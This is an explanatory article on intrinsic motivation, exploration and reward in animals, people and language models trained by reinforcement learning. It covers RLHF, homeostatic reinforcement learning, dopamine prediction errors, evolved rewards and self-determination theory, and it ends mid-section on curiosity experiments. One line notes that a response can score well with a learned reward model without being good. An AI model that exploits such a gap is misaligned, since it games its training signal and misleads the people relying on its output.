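# Intrinsic motivation and exploration in humans, animals and language models trained by reinforcement learning

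## Reward, motivation and exploration: the basic terms

Intrinsic motivation is the psychologist's term for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, not because of what it brings. Exploration means giving up some immediate reward to find something out. The two often go together. Animals learn a great deal from food, pain and other outcomes tied to survival, but many also investigate new places without being fed for it, and people spend years on goals they set themselves. Since the early 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to build something similar into machines, mostly through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also go through a good deal of reinforcement learning, which raises the question of whether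 such training gives them, or could give them, anything comparable to curiosity or to a person's own goals.

### Reinforcement learning in one example

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a reward. A reward here is only a number that training is meant to increase, whereas psychologists use the word for an outcome that an animal or person will work for. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Learning means changing the policy to increase total reward over time.

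Suppose a diner has ten evenings left in a town. One restaurant is familiar, and the diner would rate every meal there a 7. Another has just opened, and the diner thinks it is equally likely to be a 9 or a 4. The diner will know which after one visit. Going to the familiar restaurant is exploitation, which means using what the agent already knows. Trying the new one is exploration.

For a single dinner, the familiar place is the better choice, because the new one has an expected score of only 6.5. Over ten evenings, the familiar place gives a total of 70. If the diner tries the new place first, that evening gives 6.5 on average. On the other nine, the diner goes to whichever place has the better food, and its score is equally likely to be a 9 or a 7, or 8 on average. The expected total is 78.5. The field calls this total value, the reward an agent can expect from now on, as opposed to the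 reward of the next step. Trying the new place first has a higher value than going to the familiar one, even though its immediate expected reward is lower. With two evenings left, it still raises the expected total by half a point, but with only one left it would be a mistake.

Real problems rarely have such simple odds, and many programs explore more crudely. They usually take the action that currently looks best and occasionally take a random one.

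The diner in the example does not need to be curious. The visit is worthwhile only for the sake of later dinners, and the calculation is the same for someone who dislikes new places. Researchers have often hoped that curiosity would solve the problem of when to explore, but Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, do not assume that curiosity must serve reward in this way. They suggest that it might be most interesting in a learner with no lasting objective.

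### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training steps.

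In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a very large amount of text through the network and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model picks up broad knowledge of the world, but it has only learned to continue text and may not follow an instruction. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers train it on pairs of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, where the terms from the diner example apply again. The last column of the table below follows Yang and colleagues, except for the entry on value, which applies the general definition.

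| Term | The diner | A language model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Situation, or state | The evenings left and what the diner knows of the restaurants | The prompt and the response so far |
| Action | Choosing a restaurant | Producing the next token |
| Policy | The diner's rule for choosing | The model itself, with its probabilities for the next token |
| Reward | The score of one dinner | Usually a single number at the end of the response |
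| Value | The total score to expect over the remaining evenings | The reward to expect, given the response so far |

The reward can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of response people preferred. They then have the language model write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward is only a prediction of what people would like, a response can score well without being good.

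Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the code written for a programming task against tests. The method became widely known when the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1 and showed that it can substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

After training, people use the model, normally with its weights fixed. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe a model at this stage as a fixed function from context to probabilities for the next token. The context is the text the model is working from: the user's request, its own earlier output and, if it can run commands, their results. A model can improve within a session because the context grows, which researchers call in-context learning. The improvement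 is lost when the context is gone, unless another part of the system has stored it. In ordinary use the model also receives no reward, and any effect of RLHF and RLVR on its weights came earlier, during training.

The leading language models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Yang and colleagues call central to the training that follows pretraining. The open questions are which rewards developers use and what those rewards produce. When the reward is for predicted approval or a correct answer, a model gets reward for finding something out only if the finding leads to a better-liked or more correct response.

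### Intrinsic reward and intrinsic motivation

Motivation differs in kind as well as in amount. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) illustrates this with two students who work equally hard at the same homework, one out of curiosity and the other to win a teacher's approval. The curious student is intrinsically motivated, while the other is extrinsically motivated, which means acting for an outcome separate from the activity. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) lists play, exploration and activities driven by curiosity as typical examples of intrinsic motivation.

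A freely chosen action can still be extrinsically motivated. A student who willingly does homework because it will help in a chosen career is extrinsically motivated on this definition, since the career is a separate outcome. Extrinsic motivation can also come from within the person. Ryan and Deci count working to avoid feeling guilty as extrinsic, for example. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) also separates the source of a motivation from the reason for the action. Hunger arises inside a rat's body, but a rat that searches a kitchen out of hunger does so to get food, so its motivation is extrinsic.

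The researcher Gianluca Baldassarre, quoted in *Learning autonomy in two or three steps*, draws the distinction differently. In Baldassarre's view, extrinsic motivations depend on the needs of the body, and intrinsic ones on changes in the knowledge and skills held in the brain. This version leaves out enjoyment and is much closer to something a programmer could compute.

Intrinsic reward is a training signal that programmers compute from the agent's own learning, from novelty or from the agent's control over its environment, and not from success at an assigned task. Extrinsic reward is reward for a separate outcome, such as food, money or a correct answer. Ady and colleagues explain that extrinsic reward is part of the problem, so the designer of the learning method has to take it as given, while intrinsic reward is part of the method. Designers either add intrinsic reward to the extrinsic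 reward as a bonus or use it alone. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common way to add them, a weighted sum in which one coefficient sets the balance.

Ady and colleagues warn that "intrinsic reward" does not mean the same thing in computing as in psychology. In the computing sense, an intrinsic reward may or may not produce intrinsic motivation. Suppose a programmer trains a simulated robot in a maze and awards a point whenever it enters a square for the first time in a run. The points are an intrinsic reward because they depend on novelty and the robot has no task. Training might produce a robot that heads for unvisited squares in any maze, or one that has memorised a single long route through the training maze and bumps into walls everywhere else. Both would earn full points in the training maze. Even the first robot was rewarded for each new square, as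 a pupil might be paid for each new book, so the reward does not show whether it explores for the sake of exploring.

Intrinsic rewards for novelty also differ from curiosity as people know it. Ady and colleagues describe a reader who finishes a gripping novel and goes straight back to the bookshop, but does not buy the same book again. The reader wants to know something in particular, such as how the characters got out of the locked room, and stops wanting it on finding out. An agent, by contrast, can receive a novelty reward only after reaching the new thing, when it is no longer new, and the reward then draws the agent back to what it has already seen. Many designs shrink the reward with each visit, which limits the repetition but still gives the agent nothing in particular to look for.

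Training on extrinsic reward alone could also leave an agent with a habit of exploring, if exploring had often led to correct answers. Evolution is a rough parallel, since it selects for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that play.

### Three questions to keep apart

People who ask whether a machine is curious may be asking how well it explores when a task requires it (exploration skill), how much it explores when nothing requires it (exploration tendency), or whether it explores from any motive of its own. The answers can differ for the same agent. A toddler who empties every drawer in the house has a strong tendency to explore but little skill. A robot vacuum cleaner can map an unfamiliar flat thoroughly without anyone asking for a map, but few people would conclude that it wants to know the layout.

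When a hungry rat searches an unfamiliar maze for food at the end of one arm, its skill at exploring affects how soon it finds the food and how often it returns to arms it has already checked. If the rat has already been fed and the maze is empty, how much it still walks about and sniffs shows its tendency to explore. Ryan and Deci recount that experimenters found exploration without reward in many animals. The rat's motive is harder to establish, because it may be looking for a way out or for its next meal. An experimenter has to rule out such reasons before concluding that the rat is interested in the maze itself.

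To test how skilled a child is at exploring a strange house on a first visit, one could ask which of five switches works the porch light and watch whether the child tries them one at a time. To test the child's tendency to explore, one could set no task, leave the room and see whether the child explores anyway. Psychologists have a standard test of this second kind, called the "free choice" measure. The experimenter has participants work on a task, tells them that they will not have to do any more of it, and leaves them alone with the task and some other things to do. The time they spend on the task measures their tendency to continue. The experimenter takes a longer time as a sign of stronger intrinsic motivation, which assumes, as Ryan and Deci state openly, that the participants have no extrinsic reason to continue. That assumption would be false for a child who expects praise for carrying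 on. Psychologists often also ask people how interesting they found the task.

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. The unfamiliar place it explores is a codebase, the files that make up a piece of software. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted a complete solution to the assigned task in the agent's surroundings. They recorded whether the agent came across the solution and whether it then interacted with it, for example by opening the file, without being told to. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line, the agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but interacted with it in only 37–50%.

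The experiment is not a clean test of tendency, because the agents had a task that the file would have helped with. Some may also have ignored the file because their training discouraged copying answers. The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A, all from 2025, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Engländer and colleagues define "environmental curiosity", which is what they measure, as a capability in one place and a tendency in another, and the difference matters for interpreting their results. When they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of discovered solutions that it went on to use rose from about 18% to 46%. The weights did not change, so the rate depends on the settings as well as the model. Of the prompts they compared, an instruction to investigate every file found gave the highest rate. An agent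 given that instruction explores because the task requires it, so its score is evidence of capability rather than tendency.

Even if an agent opened every file unprompted, the third question would remain open, because its training may have rewarded opening files. Asking the agent for its reasons would help less than asking the child, because it was pretrained on many people's descriptions of their own curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a curious agent by how it works. The agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions based on how much they are likely to improve the predictions, and retain what it has learned beyond the current context. An open-ended curious agent must also choose for itself what to investigate. Engineers can check whether a system meets these conditions, but whether meeting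 them amounts to having a motive is a separate philosophical question.

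## Reward tied to survival in animals

People often contrast animals, which learn from rewards tied to survival, with humans, who also pursue goals of their own. "Tied to survival" can mean two things. Water may be rewarding because the animal's body is short of water at that moment. An outcome can also be rewarding because ancestors that found it rewarding left more offspring, regardless of what the animal needs now. Play may well be tied to survival in this evolutionary sense, even though it doesn't feed the animal.

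A survival-based reward, in the strict sense, is an outcome an animal will work for because it brings the body closer to the state it needs to stay alive. Animals also work for things that only predict such an outcome, like a light that comes on before food. Psychologists call the food a primary reward and the light a secondary one.

### Reward as a fall in bodily need

The psychologist Clark Hull's theory of motivation dominated the field in the 1940s and 1950s. In Hull's theory, a bodily deficit produces a drive such as hunger, and reducing the drive strengthens the behaviour that reduced it. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put a version of Hull's idea into the mathematics of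 reinforcement learning.

They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing the body regulates. The set point H\* is the ideal state. Drive is the distance of the current state H from the set point, and reward is the fall in drive that an outcome brings:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here K is the change the outcome makes to the body, and m and n are constants that determine how the deficits combine. Setting m and n to 2 gives straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

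Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. One unit of water would leave it 3 short of each and lower its drive to √18, or about 4.243, for a reward of 0.757. One unit of food would leave deficits of 2 and 4 and lower its drive to √20, or about 4.472, for a reward of 0.528. The animal should go for the water. If it were 10 units short of food instead of 3, the reward for the same drink would be only 0.330, because a large need makes it less rewarding to meet a different one. Keramati and Gutkin point out that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals, and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Taking in more than the animal needs also counts as punishment in this model. If an animal is 3 units short of food and has all the water it needs, drinking one more unit would raise its drive from 3 to 3.162.

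With straight-line distance, each unit of food is worth exactly 1 to an animal with only one need, however hungry it is. But rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, so Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, reducing a single deficit from 4 to 3 is worth 7, while reducing it from 2 to 1 is worth 3.

Their main result is that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can, as long as it discounts the future, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, the total comes to

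D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The animal cannot change D₀, so it can only increase its total by having less need, and having it sooner. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the total depends only on where the animal starts and ends. An animal that nearly died of thirst on the way to the river would then do as well as one that walked straight there.

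The theory also explains why animals act before they have a deficit, which Hull's could not. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, the experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learns the same response, because warming up early keeps it closer to its set point later.

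Saccharin is harder to explain because animals seek it even though it has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates what food and drink will do for the body from taste and smell, and that saccharin produces an overestimate. This would also explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. To model overeating, however, they add a term to the reward for how tasty the food is, regardless of need, so part of the reward is no longer strictly tied to survival. If taste can have its own term, novelty could plausibly have one too.

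### What dopamine neurons signal

A thirsty animal has to learn which actions lead to water. Much of the evidence for how it does this comes from neurons in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing fell well below its resting rate exactly when the juice was due.

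Schultz and colleagues explain this pattern with a formula from reinforcement learning, the reward prediction error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

V(t) is the value, or total future reward, that the animal predicts at time t, and r(t) is the reward it receives then. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The animal uses this error to correct its predictions. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the formula gives the following values.

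| Event | r(t) | V(t + 1) | V(t) | δ(t) | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Fired a burst |
| Light, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Fired a burst |
| Juice, after learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Kept to their resting rate |
| No juice when it was due | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Fell below their resting rate |

The formula fits well despite its simplicity, and Schultz and colleagues report that 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons show these responses. In a later review, *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, Schultz (2010) adds that the neurons scale their response to how much the rewards vary.

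The formula doesn't specify what r is. Schultz and colleagues assume that the neurons receive some measure of reward value. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, trained monkeys to bid for juice. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and the responses of their dopamine neurons varied with the bids. So r seems to reflect what the juice is worth to the monkey at that moment, not only how much there is. Keramati and Gutkin's fall in drive is one candidate for r. The neurons may also respond to other things, because Schultz and colleagues found that new stimuli activate them, though usually for only a few presentations.

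The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "wanting", the motivation to pursue a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Dopamine seems to matter more for wanting. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them. But they still lick their lips at sugar, as healthy rats do, whereas rats gape at bitter tastes. Experimenters can use these reactions to estimate liking without making the rats work for a reward. Liking depends more on the brain's own opioids. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which drugs that block opioids made tasty food less pleasant to people, but they also cite evidence that opioids raise dopamine levels, so the two systems are not fully separate.

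In Berridge's theory, which Keramati and Gutkin dispute in part, an animal learns the value of a cue as if its body were in a standard state, and its current need then multiplies that value. Keramati and Gutkin object that the animals in the ethanol experiment began to warm up while their temperature was still normal. Under Berridge's theory, the cue should have had no effect at that point, because the animals had no need that would multiply its value. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory with an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the state of the body.

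Reinforcement learning has an obvious counterpart to wanting but not to liking. Its reward changes what an agent pursues, roughly as wanting does. Nothing in the formula for δ corresponds to enjoyment, although enjoyment is part of how psychologists define intrinsic motivation.

### Where an animal's rewards come from

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, look to natural selection to explain why animals find food rewarding. An animal can't wait until the end of its life to learn how many descendants it will have, so it needs rewards along the way. Natural selection favours animals whose rewards lead to behaviour that produces more offspring.

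To study this in simulation, the researchers choose a type of learning agent, a range of environments and a measure of fitness, which scores a whole life. They then try out many reward functions. A reward function is the rule that gives the agent its reward in each situation. Each agent learns during its lifetime from its own rewards and never sees its fitness score. The best reward function, r\*, is the one whose agents turn out fittest on average:

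r\* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns with a given reward function in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over environments and lives. The obvious candidate for r\* is what Singh and colleagues call fitness-based reward, which rewards exactly the events that count towards fitness.

In the simplest simulation by Singh and colleagues, some reward functions worked better than rewarding fitness alone. The agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. The penalty had to be small, because some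 reward functions favoured avoiding thirst so strongly that the agents did not eat often enough.

Another simulation produced behaviour closer to play. The agent could get food only by opening a box and eating at once, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agents' 20,000-step lives. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty when a box was half open (−0.01) than when none was (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Those with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

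*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, has the clearest result for exploration. A simulated bird searched for a worm that was always at the end of one of three short corridors. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could not see a worm until it was on the same square, and it planned as if only what it could currently see mattered, so it could not take into account which corridors it had just checked. The researchers combined a reward for eating with a reward for actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place, and searched for the best weights.

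Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.086 worms. They got stuck because they kept expecting food where they had found it before. Birds that moved at random ate 60.51. Birds given the best combination of rewards for eating and for neglected actions ate 408.70, and the weight on neglected actions (0.989) was much larger than the weight on eating (0.147). The reward for neglected actions kept these birds moving from corridor to corridor throughout their lives.

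A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked would have needed much less reward for exploring. Singh and colleagues argue that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor model of the world. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by trying to maximise its number of descendants. The researchers also gave the bird its measure of how recently it had taken each action, and used the search only to find how much that measure should count. The simulations therefore show that natural selection could favour a direct reward for exploring, but experiments on animals are needed to establish whether it has done so in any real species.

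Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, depending on how directly the rewarded activity serves fitness. This is a reasonable way to classify reward functions, but psychologists distinguish the two by why the individual acts. Sex falls near the extrinsic end of Singh and colleagues' scale, although most people who have sex are not trying to have children. An evolutionary origin also does not settle whether a system has motives of its own. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which compares reward with evolutionary fitness, concludes that evolutionary ideas alone cannot supply a formal account of agency.

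### Learning and exploring without food

In the best-known experiment on learning without a survival-based reward, from 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. Until then, the third group had improved only a little and made many more wrong turns than the rats that were fed every day. Once the food appeared, the third group quickly caught up with the fed group and then did slightly better. These rats must have learned a good deal about the maze in the first ten days without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning.

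Leaving food out of the maze does not guarantee that the rats get no reward. A rat may find it rewarding to be taken out of the maze and returned to its home cage, for instance. The rats were also hungry, so they may well have been looking for food all along. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviews 48 introductory psychology textbooks and lists two persistent errors about the experiment: that it proves animals learn without any reward, and that behavioural theories cannot explain the results. The experiment is good evidence that rats can learn the layout of a maze before it is of any use to them, but much weaker evidence that they explore for the sake of exploring.

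In work published in 1950, Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles made of parts such as pins, hooks and latches. The monkeys got no food or other reward for solving them, but as Singh and colleagues recount, they worked at them energetically for hours. Harlow argued that this required a drive to manipulate things, separate from hunger and thirst. Relief from boredom may be part of the explanation, since a caged monkey has little else to do, but boredom is also separate from hunger and thirst.

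Singh and colleagues also describe monkeys that pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window, and hungry rats that under some conditions explored unfamiliar places instead of eating. Rats have even crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new. Two findings count against the explanation a follower of Hull could give, that exploration is a secondary reward because these animals had learned earlier in life that it leads to food. First, the chance to explore keeps its power even when no primary reward follows, whereas a secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward continues to follow it fairly often. Second, children begin to explore very soon after birth, before they could have had much opportunity to learn that exploring leads to food.

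Keramati and Gutkin's model could account for all this by adding a dimension for stimulation, with its own set point. The animal would then explore whenever it had too little stimulation. But if researchers can add a new need for every unexplained behaviour, the theory is no longer much of a claim about survival.

Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka tested whether monkeys want information that they cannot use. A monkey chose between coloured targets by looking at one of them, and some seconds later it received either a large or a small drink of water. The choice affected only whether the monkey found out the size of the drink in advance, from the shape of a cue, and not the size itself. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a version with three targets, which led to an informative cue 100%, 50% or 0% of the time. The monkeys strongly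 preferred the 100% target to the 50% target, and the 50% target to the 0% target.

If water were the only reward, the monkeys should have been indifferent between informative and uninformative cues. If a large drink is worth 1, a small one is worth 0, and the two are equally likely, a monkey expects 0.5 before the cue. An informative cue raises this to 1 or lowers it to 0, so the prediction error is +0.5 or −0.5, which averages to zero. In 2009 Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also reported that the same dopamine neurons that signal expected water signal expected information.

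*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* attributes the monkeys' preference, which looks like curiosity, to the pleasure of looking forward to a reward. Once a cue has promised the large drink, the monkey can savour the prospect until the water comes. On this account, the monkey wants good news about water and might show no interest in facts unrelated to a drink. The experiment rules out that monkeys value information only for its use, but it does not show that they value knowledge in general.

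### How far the contrast with people holds

Animals, like people, are motivated by more than bodily needs. Monkeys work at puzzles that relieve no such need, and rats put up with pain to see a new place. Defining survival-based reward in evolutionary terms doesn't separate animals from people either, since natural selection presumably shaped human curiosity too.

People may still differ from other animals in setting themselves distant goals, and the case for a difference is much stronger here than for curiosity. Harlow's monkeys did not think up the puzzles, and the monkeys in the information experiment could choose only among the targets on the screen. In both cases, what interested the animal was in front of it or would be within seconds. Someone who decides at forty to learn the cello is working towards a skill they do not yet have, and may practise for years with little to show for it.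 None of these experiments gave an animal the chance to do anything similar, so they are only weak evidence that animals cannot.

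## Goals that people set for themselves

Gareth Wild spent six years parking in each of the 211 spaces of his local supermarket's car park in Bromley, south-east London. One space was presumably much like another to him until he decided to use them all, which made each unused space worth finding. This kind of motivation is abstract, because the goal meets no bodily need, and self-generated, because nobody assigned the goal. Reaching such a goal becomes rewarding because the person has adopted it.

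People can pursue such a goal without intrinsic motivation as psychologists define it. Wild may have found the parking dull and wanted only the completed list, an outcome separate from the activity. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, give the example of an amateur painter who paints for the love of it but also wants a beautiful painting at the end. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a spectrum.

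### How a goal creates a reward

Juechems and Summerfield argue in *Where does value come from?* that the brain has to work out rewards for itself. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment supplies them, as a video game supplies points, but the taste of an apple reaches the brain through the ordinary senses, with no value attached. To explain how the brain assigns value, they extend Keramati and Gutkin's theory of hunger and thirst to things like money, career and moral worth. In their account, reward is the fall in a person's distance from a goal.

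After using 100 spaces, Wild had 111 to go. Using a new space reduced his distance from the goal to 110, for a reward of 1, while reusing an old one gave him nothing. Without the goal, a new space would not have brought him this reward.

Taken literally, this theory makes giving up very attractive. If Wild had dropped the goal with 111 spaces to go, his distance would have fallen to zero at once, giving him a reward of 111. Giving up rarely feels so rewarding, so the theory needs a further rule, perhaps that only progress towards a fixed goal counts. People tend to stick to goals they have chosen, sometimes at a loss. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that this stubbornness is useful, partly because it keeps people going when no tangible reward is near.

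Some of Juechems and Summerfield's evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers who seemed to go home once they had earned a set amount, even on busy days. The economist Henry Farber later examined a much larger set of trip records and found that drivers mostly worked longer when they could earn more. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. With two lions and six elephants, one more lion was worth more than any number of extra elephants. People tended to choose the animal they were short of, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the experimenters, rather than the participants, set the goal, and they paid for progress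 towards it.

Molinaro and Collins go further and define reward as a signal of how well an agent is doing against its current goal. A marathon runner who hoped to finish in under four hours will be pleased with 3:58 and disappointed with 4:02, although the times are almost the same. On this definition, even food is a reward only because it serves the body's goal of staying fed. The danger is that "all rewards depend on goals" becomes true by definition. Juechems and Summerfield are more cautious and accept that people do some things simply because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when already full.

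Neither theory explains well where goals come from. If reward is progress towards a goal, explaining the choice of goal by its reward is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals are steps towards meeting basic needs and that people pick up others from friends or advertising, but they admit they do not know how people arrive at goals and think the process is partly arbitrary. Molinaro and Collins treat choosing a goal as a decision like any other. Someone might decide to become a doctor because of the salary, because a parent is one, because they are making good progress in biology, or for no particular reason. Molinaro and Collins accept that the theory is circular, but think people may work this way. Success at a goal makes a person more likely to choose it again, which could explain how lasting interests, and perhaps addictions, develop.

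Pursuing a goal may also be useful even when reaching it is not. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that even a foolish or unachievable goal gives structure to a person's thinking. A child who wants to trap a monster in the kitchen has to consider where monsters hide and what they might eat, and can judge each idea by whether it would help to catch one. Some of these ideas may still be useful after the child has forgotten the monster. This could explain why evolution would favour a taste for arbitrary goals, even though the child's aim is to catch the monster rather than to think better.

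Children also make easy goals harder. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which children fetched things from a room efficiently when an adult asked for them, but added needless steps, such as following a pattern on the floor, when the task was a game. *Not Playing by the Rules* suggests that the pleasure may come from choosing the difficulty rather than from the difficulty itself, since few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. Many other animals play too, but Chu argues in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* that human play differs in the variety of its goals.

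### Self-determination theory and the effect of outside rewards

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan made choice central to self-determination theory, their account of motivation. They argue that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (the sense that one's actions are one's own), competence (the sense of being effective) and relatedness (the sense of being connected to others). Activities that satisfy these needs tend to sustain intrinsic motivation. Satisfying them also helps people adopt others' goals as their own. A teenager who starts running because a doctor advised it may come to value fitness, and later to think of running as part of who they are. Their motivation is still extrinsic, but it is much more autonomous than if they ran to avoid a parent's anger.

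The theory predicts that a reward can reduce interest if it makes people feel controlled. Deci tested this in a study published in 1971, using Soma, a puzzle whose seven pieces form a cube and many other shapes. Twenty-four students each came for three sessions. In the second session, Deci paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Every session included an eight-minute free-choice period, when the students were alone with the puzzle and some magazines. The table gives the average time they spent on the puzzle in that period.

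| Group | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in the second session only | 248 seconds | 314 seconds | 199 seconds |
| Never paid | 214 seconds | 206 seconds | 242 seconds |

From the first session to the third, the time fell by about 50 seconds in the paid group and rose by 28 in the other. This is the undermining effect: after a reward is given and then withdrawn, people do less of an activity than they would have done without it. With only 12 students in each group, however, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Praise did not have this effect in another of Deci's experiments, which fits the theory, since people can learn from praise that they are competent without feeling controlled.

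Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published stronger evidence in 1973. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, they put the pens out in the classroom and watched through a one-way mirror. The children who had been promised a certificate spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 18.1% for those who got a surprise certificate and 16.7% for those who got none. The certificate itself can't have caused the difference, because the children in the surprise group received it too. Lepper and colleagues thought that children who had agreed to draw for a prize came to see drawing as something they did for prizes.

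Psychologists have since argued about how general the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce combined the results of 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. They found a negative effect mainly when people expected a tangible reward for doing a task, however well they did it. Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They found that rewards for taking part reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Positive feedback increased that time by 0.33 standard deviations.

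Much of the disagreement came from how the two sides handled boring tasks. Deci and colleagues focused on activities that people already found interesting, since a reward can hardly undermine an interest that isn't there. In a further analysis in 2001, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko reported that rewards increased the time people later spent on dull tasks, and that the effect on interesting tasks depended on how people earned the reward. Both sides accept that promising people a prize just for doing something they already enjoy can make them do less of it afterwards. They disagree about rewards for doing well, which are more like the rewards of school and work. Critics of self-determination theory also offer other explanations for the drop, such as disappointment when the payments stop.

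The undermining effect shows that rewards do not always add together. If money and interest did, paying a student in the second session should not have changed the student's interest in the third. The effect also makes it harder to explain interest in a puzzle as learned from rewards for similar activities, because on the simplest version of that account, another reward should strengthen the interest.

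### Experiments on curiosity

In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues looked for signs that people find answers rewarding in themselves. They scanned the brains of 19 students at the California Institute of Technology while the students read 40 trivia questions. The students silently guessed each answer, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence from 0 to 100%, and then saw the correct answer.

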